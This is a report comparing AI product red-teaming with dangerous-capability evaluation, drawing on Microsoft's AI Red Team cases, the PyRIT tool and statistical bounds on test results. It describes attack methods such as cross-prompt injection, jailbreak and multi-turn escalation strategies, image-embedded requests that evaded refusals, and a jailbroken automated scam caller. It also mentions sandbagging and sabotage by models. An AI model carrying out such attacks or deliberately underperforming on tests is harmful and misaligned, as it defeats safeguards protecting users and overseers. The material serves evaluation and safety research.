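# Product red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluation: which skills, methods and threat models carry over

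## Two kinds of testing, and what transfer between them would mean

Companies that build AI systems test them for danger in two ways. Product red-teaming tests an AI product, before or after release, for harmful output, bias, misuse and security flaws. The testers, called a red team, act as attackers would, or as users who run into a failure by accident. Dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model, used as effectively as possible, could do or enable severe large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a serious cyberattack. The two look similar because both involve giving a model difficult requests and grading its responses, but they have separate histories and different standards for what counts as a result.

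### Where each practice came from

Security departments have long paid people to break into their own employers' systems, and AI red-teaming began as a branch of that work. Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team first looked for ordinary security vulnerabilities and for inputs that would evade older machine-learning models. Chatbots widened the job because they can cause harm without a security breach, for example by producing hate speech or giving a bad answer to a person in despair. Microsoft calls these responsible-AI harms, meaning harmful or unfair content and its effects on people.

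Capability evaluation entered company policy in September 2023, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy committed Anthropic to stricter safeguards if a model's abilities passed a certain level. A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or limits on access. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it rewrote the policy. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

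A threshold typically names an outcome and the people who might bring it about. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, far more than the harm from an offensive image or stolen emails.

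### Finding a failure and bounding an ability

A red team succeeds if it finds one bad output. A tester who finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to break its safety rules, can record it so that a colleague can try to reproduce it and the product's developers can work on a fix. Teams that want to quantify their results report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts or goals that a grader counts as successful.

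A red-teaming result is harder to interpret when the team finds nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) states that a red team's failure to identify an issue does not imply that there isn't one.

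A capability evaluation that clears a model has to support the much stronger claim that no realistic user could get the dangerous result. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required the company to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential routes to harm and had tested every substantial one. The company needed strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Researchers with a realistic attacker's resources had to try to get useful results from the model and fail. The company also had to forecast, informally, how far scores might rise before the next round of tests. If it could not show all this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

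So the burden is on the company to rule out the danger. OpenAI followed the same logic with its Astra model in 2026. After preliminary tests, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first model the company judged to have reached that level.

Writers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, call the claim that clears a model an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form. A red team lists the strategies by which someone could cause unacceptable outcomes with an unrestricted model, then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. The model must fail these tasks even after its developers fine-tune it (train it further) to do them. *Towards evaluations-based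 safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds a scoring step in which evaluators turn each result into a probability that the model can solve the task, then combine these into one probability for the capability as a whole. The red team's job in this argument is to imagine strategies and design tests, and one premise is that it does so about as well as real attackers would.

How much can a run of failures prove? Suppose a team makes 50 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and none succeeds. If the true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

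(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The team can claim, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 5.8%. (The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the number of trials, which gives 6% here.) That result is still consistent with a model that gives the dangerous answer once in every 20 tries, and an attacker would more likely than not get the answer from such a model within 20 attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same method to larger tests. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful outputs below 5%, and if it is one in ten thousand, about 30,000.

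Even the 5.8% holds only for the kind of prompts and tools that the team tried. Kaur points out that the success rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model. If the attacker gets a longer conversation, or software that lets the model run code, the rate may change even though the model hasn't. Harm could also come from requests that are rare in the test prompts but common among real users. A test that finds no harm therefore puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without some further assumption linking the test to real use.

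Fifty prompts are also not always 50 independent trials. If the team wrote ten variations on each of five templates, and results within a template were even weakly correlated (at 0.1), the standard correction would divide the sample by 1.9. That would leave about 26 effective trials and a bound closer to roughly 11%. By Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.

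This is awkward for product red teams, whose best people probe adaptively. Kaur does leave a way for skill to count. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones (the figures are illustrative). A single failure of that campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the harm occurs once in a thousand tries, a fixed set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to cut the odds as much. Now suppose a second campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failures in a row of the second campaign are weaker evidence than one failure of the first. An attack success rate cannot distinguish the two campaigns. A laboratory needs a positive control, a reference model that it knows to have the dangerous ability, to measure how often the campaign succeeds against such a model. It also needs some estimate of how often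 the same campaign succeeds against an acceptable model. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the campaign's success rate on them.

### What a model does and what it could do

All these counts measure what a model does when asked (its behaviour), not what it could do (its capability). A refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because it may show only that training has taught the model to decline requests worded that way. The refusal can be the result a product team wants, but it makes it harder to measure whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

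Anthropic's 2025 rules therefore required evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the model were possible, and to test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. A version without refusal training is called a helpful-only model. Removing refusals is only the start of elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, surrounding software or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including letting the model write out its reasoning before answering and taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, still records the risk of a serious underestimate as low. A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans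 to elicit hard enough to overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the true score.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* objects that "dangerous capability" is a muddled idea. It argues that writing malware is less a capability than a use of ordinary programming ability for a bad end, and that the phrase encourages people to confuse what a model can do with what it does. This is a good reason to define thresholds by outcomes, as the companies have mostly done, and to ask how much uplift the model provides, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have.

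Red-teaming rarely measures uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports seldom include what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. They propose dividing performance with the model by performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people can do the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which the researchers would treat as grounds for the highest scrutiny. Uplift trials measure the difference directly. When a model works alone, evaluators need to compare its score with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task.

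### The AI as target, tool or actor

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, with what resources and to what effect. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists the threat model and the criteria for success among the things that organisers of a red-teaming exercise should settle. The AI's role in the threat model matters a great deal.

An AI system can be the target of an attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and the user gets a malicious link. The victim is the product's own customer, and the attack would work even on a model with no knowledge of biology. Product red-teaming commonly tests for this kind of attack.

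An attacker can also use the AI as a tool, in which case the threat comes from the customer and both kinds of testing apply. A red team tests whether the safeguards fail, and a capability evaluation measures whether the AI's help would matter if they did. Anthropic's 2025 policy separated the two. Evaluators first measured the model without its safety training. If it had crossed the threshold, or if they could not show that it hadn't, Anthropic required red-teaming to demonstrate that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently from the deployed system. An attacker must defeat a protected model's safeguards before misusing it, so the AI is a target before it is a tool, and jailbreaking skill is useful again. But passing still requires showing that attackers cannot readily get such help, which raises the same difficulties as the 50 clean trials.

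Such tests matter more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on a system's inability to cause serious harm, and that developers would have to argue from safeguards once systems crossed the capability thresholds. Astra has crossed the threshold for cybersecurity.

Finally, the AI itself can be the actor, with no human attacker, so a red team that works by impersonating attackers and unlucky users has nobody to impersonate. OpenAI's thresholds cover what a model might do on its own as well as what it might help someone do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, with access to sensitive assets and enough independence to plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Another covers systems that could automate the work of large research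 teams. Capability evaluations test whether a model has these abilities, partly by measuring its time horizon, the length of task it can finish. Whether it would be inclined to use them is a separate question, which Anthropic plans to address with alignment assessments.

### Bias testing and misuse testing

The phrase "bias and misuse" covers two kinds of product test that have little in common. In bias testing, evaluators assume an ordinary user and measure how often a pattern appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe testing an image generator with prompts for people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender. The team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss is not enough to show bias. If 40 of the 50 bosses were men, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 66% to 90%, which is imprecise but clearly lopsided.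 Fifty trials suffice here because the stereotype is common, but they would be too few to rule out a rare catastrophic failure.

Misuse testing assumes an adversary and looks for failures. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) separate red-teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which establishes how often ordinary people run into them in regular use. A low rate among regular users offers little reassurance when the concern is one determined person, so Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish worst-case uplift for bad actors from average improvement for typical users. Dangerous-capability evaluation needs to combine the adversary from misuse testing with the attention to numbers from bias testing in the same experiment.

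### Skills, methods and threat models

When a company with a product red team takes up capability evaluation, its people's skills, its methods and its threat models might carry over. Some of these can carry over without the others.

Finding the wording that gets a useful answer out of a reluctant model is a skill that looks valuable for elicitation and for testing safeguards. Judging the answer is a separate skill that can require expertise in the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that they needed subject-matter experts to assess content that neither they nor an automated grader could evaluate, and they name medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction as fields where only such experts can judge accurately.

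Methods are the procedures, software and scoring rules. A program that sends thousands of prompts and stores the replies works the same way whether the prompts are about slurs or pathogens. The attack success rate transfers less well, because on its own it can't show that a model is unable to do something.

Threat models seem the least likely to carry over on their own. A team that has spent years on scammers and distressed teenagers has no ready account of a novice with a biology degree and several months to spare, or of a model that sabotages its developer. After testing more than a hundred products, Bullwinkel and colleagues still listed how to probe for dangerous capabilities such as persuasion, deception and replication as an open question.

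A practical test for any team, whether at Microsoft, Amazon or a frontier laboratory, is whether its results could support a decision about a capability threshold. A single alarming output usually cannot, because it shows that the model can produce the text but not how much the text would help anyone. A test that finds no dangerous capability is also insufficient unless the team can show that it tried hard enough to elicit one. An inconclusive result can support a decision, as OpenAI's first announcement about Astra did, if the company's policy specifies what to do when a danger cannot be ruled out.

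This test is demanding, and the AI companies that invented the thresholds sometimes struggle to meet it. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that its preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the results are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they are also too weak to establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

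## Microsoft's AI Red Team and its tests of over a hundred products

Microsoft's AI Red Team tests the company's AI products before release. It has published its methods, five case studies and a list of open questions, so outsiders can judge in some detail which parts of its work would be useful in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### From security flaws to harmful content

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the team in 2018 and staffed it with cybersecurity experts, according to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024). Its job was to make machine-learning systems fail. Microsoft later said that in 2020 it released Counterfit, a program that automates attacks on such systems, and worked with the non-profit research organisation MITRE on a public catalogue of attack methods.

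In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar describes getting access to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT. The tools, procedures and taxonomy of failures that his team had built over four years did not work on it. The team had to rethink what counted as an attack, who would attempt one and what damage might follow. It had previously considered hackers and hostile states, but now also had to consider children typing obscenities and adults with bad intentions and little technical ability.

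Microsoft kept the same testers, but they had to rebuild their methods and threat models well before anyone asked them about biological weapons. Their security skills remained useful. In BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the team still gave traditional security failures the most prominent place, citing credentials left in the source code of a Copilot, one of Microsoft's AI assistants. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a flaw that a tester who had never seen a language model could have found. A video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media component, and an attacker could potentially have reached the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made video file.

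Testing for responsible-AI harms required people with different expertise from the security testers. Forough Poursabzi had been leading a group of Microsoft researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm its users or society, and the security testers joined forces with them. The combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and its members speak 17 languages between them, according to Ray. Before Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023, dozens of security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing it. Responsible-AI specialists had already tested the underlying GPT-4 model.

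Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the products into models, which customers usually reach through a cloud service, and systems, which are Copilots, plugins and other applications with a model built in. The products include every flagship Copilot and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. It has since looked for responsible-AI harms in a larger share of its operations, while continuing its security work.

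The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). These covered a small part of what the company ships, since Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the twelve months to June 2026. The red team tests the novel and high-impact ones, and product teams assess their own work under the company's general rules.

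The red team also does only part of the testing on the products it takes on. In Microsoft Research's 2025 podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, compared it to an indicator light. She said the "full workup" is measurement and evaluation, and that product developers and platform-security staff make the repairs. When the red team finds a problem, a separate measurement team works out how serious it is.

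This division matters for what carries over to capability evaluation, because a capability threshold requires someone who can put a bound on a danger, and much of Microsoft's experience in counting and bounding lies outside the red team. A company staffing a capability evaluation from its product testers would do well to recruit from both groups. Microsoft has partly joined them at the leadership level, since Westerhoff also leads the dangerous-capability testing.

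### How the team describes a threat

Bullwinkel and colleagues break every finding into the same five parts. The system is the whole product under test, and the actor is the person whose behaviour the testers imitate. The third part, a phrase borrowed from computer security, is tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is a broad stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance; a technique is a way of completing a stage, such as a jailbreak; and a procedure is the list of steps someone else would need to repeat the attack. The weakness is whatever made the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows.

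In the case of the email assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a scammer's message, the system is the assistant together with the mail it reads, and the actor is the scammer. The technique is cross-prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will process for someone else. It exploits a weakness common to language models, which often fail to tell their operator's instructions from the text they are meant to process. The impact depends on where the malicious link leads. It might install malware on the user's computer or steal their data.

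Where they can, the testers match tactics and techniques to entries in MITRE's two public catalogues, ATT&CK for conventional attacks and ATLAS for attacks on AI. A security engineer at another company can then understand the finding without learning Microsoft's own terms. The product team, not the red team, is responsible for devising the fix.

Many of the team's tests imitate an ordinary person who gets a harmful answer by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than a jailbreaker extracting the same content on purpose. That seems right for a chatbot that produces slurs, but with weapons the jailbreaker is surely worse, because someone who stumbles on a dangerous protocol while doing homework is very unlikely to use it.

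The scheme has some large gaps compared with the threat models behind capability thresholds. It has no entry for the actor's money, training or time, or for what the actor could have done without the AI. It also defines the actor as a person, so a model that sabotages its own developer doesn't obviously fit.

In three of the five published cases, the testers entered poor safety training as the weakness. A product team can use that finding to improve the training, but a capability evaluator first has to establish whether the model has an ability that needs guarding. Bullwinkel and colleagues invite other teams to adapt the scheme, and adding entries for resources and for a comparison without AI would be easy, but filling them in for a biological attack would take knowledge from outside the scheme.

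### Lessons from the first hundred products

The team advises testers to decide first what could go wrong for real people, then work backwards to how an attacker or an unlucky user could cause it. This method should carry over well to dangerous-capability evaluation, because companies define capability thresholds by outcomes. But a product team judges impact by where the model is used, so the same model is a modest risk as a creative writing assistant and a much greater one when it summarises patient records. A capability evaluator has to consider uses that the developer never planned, including use by someone who has stolen the model.

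The team also uses a model's abilities to decide which tests to skip. A small model that can't read text in an unusual encoding won't follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing for that wastes time. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to weapons, arguing that a smaller model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of them and may not need that assessment. This is a reasonable way to ration effort, but it assumes how much the model knows, which a capability evaluation is meant to measure.

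More capable models can also be easier to attack. When the team tested the Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them more likely to follow a jailbreaker's instructions. Siva Kumar reports the same pattern in SC Media, based on the team's wider experience. If it holds for frontier models, those most likely to cross a dangerous-capability threshold will need the strongest safeguards, both because they could do more harm and because they are easier to jailbreak.

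Another lesson is to attack the whole system with simple methods. In one operation, the testers wrote all the prompts by hand. They used prompts in less common languages to discover the names of an application's internal functions, then planted instructions that led the application to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. In another operation, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused harmful requests when the testers typed them but often complied when they placed the same kind of request inside an image, so testing only typed requests would have made the model seem fairly safe.

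Bullwinkel and colleagues prefer simple attacks because real adversaries are more likely to use them. Academic researchers can compute strings of odd-looking text that defeat a model's safety training, but Siva Kumar's team searched the forums where people trade jailbreaks and found none of these strings. The popular jailbreaks were ordinary prose. For a product with millions of users, this is good evidence that testers should focus on simple attacks. It is weaker evidence about the rare, well-funded group that a capability evaluator worries about, because that group would have reason to pay for the more expensive computed attacks and no reason to post them on a forum.

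The team's stated goal is to raise the cost of an attack above what the attacker would gain, since researchers have shown that a long enough prompt can in principle draw out any response a model has some chance of giving. A fraudster will give up when fraud stops paying, but someone who wants to kill thousands of people has no such break-even point. Raising the cost helps against that person only if it exceeds what they can spend.

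Bullwinkel and colleagues also stress that red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed scoring method. It makes models easy to compare, but it covers only harms that someone has already defined. Red-teaming takes far more human effort and can find new kinds of harm, which benchmarks may later cover. Other teams at Microsoft run the benchmarks. Westerhoff describes the red team's approach as "hyper-custom" for each engagement, which suits a company whose products differ so much. It is less suited to threshold decisions, because a developer needs to know whether this year's model is more dangerous than last year's and can't tell from two tests with different designs.

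The published paper stresses that people remain necessary, and the case of the distressed user shows what they contribute. Testers played users who were grieving, seeking mental health advice or intending self-harm, and held long conversations with a chatbot. Microsoft is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines set out the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harms to the user by severity. With these, a tester without clinical training can apply some of a clinician's judgement. The same arrangement could work for a weapons test, with different experts writing the guidelines.

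Automated graders are a less satisfactory substitute for experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable on the specialist subjects that required experts. The graders also caused problems in areas the team knew well. At BlueHat India, the team reported that PyRIT, its open-source tool for automating attacks, had saved close to 160 hours of manual probing in one example, but that the scorer frequently broke during responsible-AI tests. Microsoft acknowledges that its own researchers have since identified "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another.

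Testers face other measurement problems besides grading. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, they may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work for the same reason. Without a detailed written policy, they may also disagree about whether the reply was harmful. Conventional security flaws are usually easier to assess because the attack works every time, an engineer can explain it, and the severity is fairly clear. People trained on such flaws have to learn statistics when they move to language models, and they need even more for capability evaluation.

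### Counting stereotypes in an image generator

The gender-bias case has the most statistical design of the five, with testers labelling 50 pictures per prompt by hand. The team wanted to know whether the image generator would reproduce stereotypes for an average user who wasn't trying to elicit them. In one prompt, they requested a picture of a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room.

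The prompts don't mention gender, so any gender pattern in the pictures comes from the generator. Each prompt is repeated because it gives a different picture each time. The prompts specify posture so that a labeller can tell the secretary from the boss without relying on the stereotype being tested. People label the pictures by hand because an AI grader might share the generator's bias.

The published account includes four representative pictures but no counts, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was. It also gives no standard for judging a count, such as an even split or the actual make-up of the workforce. If nine in ten secretaries in some country are women, a generator that draws women nine times in ten would match the workforce but still repeat the stereotype. Testers have to choose a reference point before they can interpret a count, just as capability evaluators have to choose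 a human baseline.

Fifty pictures would also be too few to check a modest repair. If developers retrained the generator and the true share of male bosses fell from 80% to 70%, a comparison of 50 pictures from each version would probably miss the change. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed per version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

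n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

Generating 290 pictures is cheap, and labelling them takes an afternoon. The same arithmetic becomes painful when each observation is a person.

### An automated phone scam

The scam case comes closest to a capability evaluation. The team wanted to know whether a state-of-the-art language model could persuade people to do risky things, and in particular whether a scammer could use one to build a fully automated caller. In its summary of the published cases, Microsoft (2025) lists dangerous capabilities among the kinds of risk covered and describes this case as a test of "risky persuasive capabilities".

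The testers first wrote a jailbreak prompt in which they assured the model that nobody would be harmed, gave it the aim of the scam and described some persuasion techniques. They then connected the model's output to realistic text-to-speech software with an adjustable tone, and its input to speech-to-text software. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. They built it from readily available tools and presented it as a proof of concept.

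This is good elicitation. The testers had a specific kind of criminal in mind and built the software a scammer would need, rather than only asking the model for a scam script and grading the text. Evaluators do the same when they want to see the most a model can achieve. The attack on users' private data took the same skill, which is probably the most useful thing a product red team could bring to a capability evaluation.

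The demonstration did not measure how persuasive the automated caller was. The team reported no success rate, so nobody can tell whether the caller would fool one person in three or one in a thousand. It also had no comparison group. Human scammers already phone people with prepared scripts, so the relevant quantity is how much better or cheaper the automated caller would be. Nor did the team decide beforehand what level of persuasive success would lead Microsoft to hold back the model or strengthen its safeguards. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training, and would have recorded the same weakness however persuasive the model was.

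Supplying the missing parts would be a substantial project. Researchers would need volunteers who had agreed to join a study without knowing which calls were fake, and would randomly assign them to an automated or human caller. Suppose the human caller persuades 10% of people to hand over a harmless stand-in for a bank password, and the automated caller persuades 15%. By the formula used above for the pictures, the researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also want a helpful-only model, so that leftover refusals didn't lower the automated caller's score.

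Even that experiment might measure the wrong thing. A human scammer who makes 40 calls a day and succeeds with one in ten would have four victims. An automated system that makes 10,000 calls a day and succeeds with one in a hundred would have 100, which is 25 times as many victims at a tenth of the success rate. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether their threat model is about skill or volume before they design the trial, and a demonstration of a single convincing call can't settle that.

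The team seems well aware of the gap, since the paper that describes the scam still treats testing for persuasion as an open question.

### Outside expertise

In April 2025 Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that his team had experts in everything from neuroscience to bioweapons. He said that before a foundation model reaches customers, the team ensures that it cannot, for example, produce a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. He did not describe the test, and a short run of failed attempts would not be enough to show that a model cannot do this.

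Microsoft's later statements are more modest. When it announced its External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft conceded that many of the highest-risk failures require expertise that "no single internal team can fully replicate". It said that outside experts are often essential to red-teaming.

Microsoft reports that over the previous year it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes that specialise in high-severity risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The ten general firms mostly add capacity, since they do work that Microsoft's testers already know. The eight specialists matter more to the question of which skills carry over, because a product team is least likely to have their knowledge.

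The External Red Team Alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some are studying how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and others how AI can help defenders. The funding should increase independent safety research, but because Microsoft doesn't direct the work, it can't count on any laboratory to test a given model before release. The second part, which Microsoft is still building, is a network of specialists who would join red-team operations. Their knowledge of a language, a region or a technical field would fill gaps in particular tests.

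Microsoft has turned to governments for help with national security risks. In May 2026 it announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which both test advanced models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* states that testing for these risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with. Some of that expertise is presumably classified, and Microsoft could not acquire classified expertise by hiring. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* presented the US agreement as a step that rival developers had also taken.

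The agreements cover methods as well as tests. The American work is meant to produce shared datasets and procedures that make adversarial testing more systematic and easier to reproduce. The team's practice was weak in both respects because the team designs each operation afresh. The British work includes ways to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them. So eight years after its founding, the team had experience from hundreds of operations, or close to it, but still needed partners for subject knowledge and part of the method.

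### The charge that red teams look only at the model

Some critics think AI red-teaming has drifted from its purpose. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term to the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Military red teams later had the task of challenging a plan and its assumptions, especially when everyone else agreed. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have reduced this to hunting for flaws in finished models, and pay too little attention to the software, institutions and people around those models.

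The critics propose red-teaming at two levels. Testers would still attack the model, but a broader exercise would cover the system's whole life, from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the start, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system will be used would take part. The critics also want companies to track each finding, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problems, because otherwise red-teaming is only for show.

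The charge of looking only at the model is wrong about Microsoft. Its testers found the FFmpeg flaw in a non-AI component, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a model alone may not work against the finished product. The team also passes its findings to people who measure the risks and fix them. The complaint about timing is stronger, because the red team mostly tests things that Microsoft has already decided to build. Its job is to identify risks, while the company's Office of Responsible AI handles questions about whether a use of AI is acceptable. That office reviewed more than 450 sensitive cases in the year to June 2026.

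The criticism only partly applies to capability evaluation, where the model is often the right thing to examine. If a model can help someone make a weapon, that ability is present in every product built on it and available to anyone who steals a copy. Filters in one application don't protect another. But evaluators can't study the model in isolation, because what it can do depends on the tools and software people attach to it. The phone scam showed that Microsoft's testers already know how to attach them.

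The older meaning of red-teaming may be more useful here than the newer one, because the strength of an inability argument depends on the red team's list of possible attacks. Someone who is good at jailbreaking may not be good at drawing up that list. Majumdar and colleagues note that many red-teamers lack training outside their technical field, and most of the planning for a biological or military threat would have to draw on such training.

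## PyRIT: what an automated red-teaming tool measures

PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Tool) is the open-source software that Microsoft's AI Red Team uses to automate its attacks. It sends adversarial prompts to an AI system in bulk, grades the replies and stores the results, which testers often summarise as an attack success rate. If a company loaded PyRIT with questions about pathogens and used its simplest grader, the success rate would mostly measure how often the model refuses rather than its dangerous capability.

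The team built PyRIT because Microsoft was producing more AI products than people could test by hand. Microsoft (2024) released it to the public that February, aiming to automate routine work and point testers to risky areas that deserved a closer look. In April 2025 Microsoft built PyRIT's attacks into the AI Red Teaming Agent, a product for its cloud customers that reports an attack success rate. Version 1.0 of PyRIT came out on 24 July 2026, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page describes version 1.2.1, which combines a command-line scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for people testing by hand and a Python framework for building custom attacks.

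### One run, step by step

Suppose a company gives its chat assistant a password and tells it to keep the password secret. Testers want to know whether an attacker could extract it. In PyRIT, they enter "extract the password" as the objective, then choose an attack, which is the component that runs the conversation and calls all the others. PyRIT's datasets supply prompts and jailbreak templates, and testers can add their own.

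A single-turn attack sends one message, while a multi-turn attack continues the conversation, often with a second model playing the attacker. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes a loop in which the attacking model writes a message, the target (the system under test) replies, and a scorer judges whether the reply meets the objective. If it doesn't, the attacking model reads the reply and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on turns. Microsoft recommends an attacking model without content moderation, because an ordinary one may refuse to write the attacks.

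Some strategies start with harmless questions and escalate gradually, going back a step when the target refuses. Others explore several lines of conversation as branches of a tree and abandon the weak ones. A request can also be split into pieces so that no single message looks unsafe. Fixed scripts need no attacking model. Multi-turn attacks tend to draw out harmful replies more reliably than single messages, but they take more requests.

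Converters can change a message's form before it reaches the target. One might translate the text, another might lay it over an image, and testers can chain several together. Microsoft explains in PyRIT's documentation that the target need not be a chatbot. For example, to test for cross-prompt injection, the technique used in the attack on the email assistant, PyRIT can place hidden instructions in a storage account that the assistant will later read.

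The scorer for the password test can search each reply for the password. PyRIT saves the messages, scores and results in a database, so a tester can check any verdict later. Microsoft designed the components so that a team can change the objective or the scorer without rewriting the rest.

### How the software decides that an attack worked

Most objectives are harder to check than a password. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that PyRIT's earliest scorers only matched text, for instance treating the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. The team then began using language models as graders. These could handle more complicated objectives, but they sometimes flagged replies that were off topic or only sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording.

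To find out how often this happened, the red team and outside vendors spent months collecting several hundred prompts and replies for people to grade by the same rules as the software. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives the results for one grader, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that counts an attack as successful whenever the target doesn't refuse. It agreed with the human graders on 85% of replies. It caught 94% of the attacks that people had judged successful, but people had judged only 79% of the attacks it reported as successes to be successful.

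Those percentages fit a set of 376 replies in which the grader wrongly passed 46 of the 189 failed attacks, a false-positive rate of about 24%. Such a rate does the most damage when the target is fairly safe. If a model truly gave a harmful answer to 2% of prompts, the expected attack success rate would be:

0.941 × 0.02 + 0.243 × 0.98 ≈ 0.26

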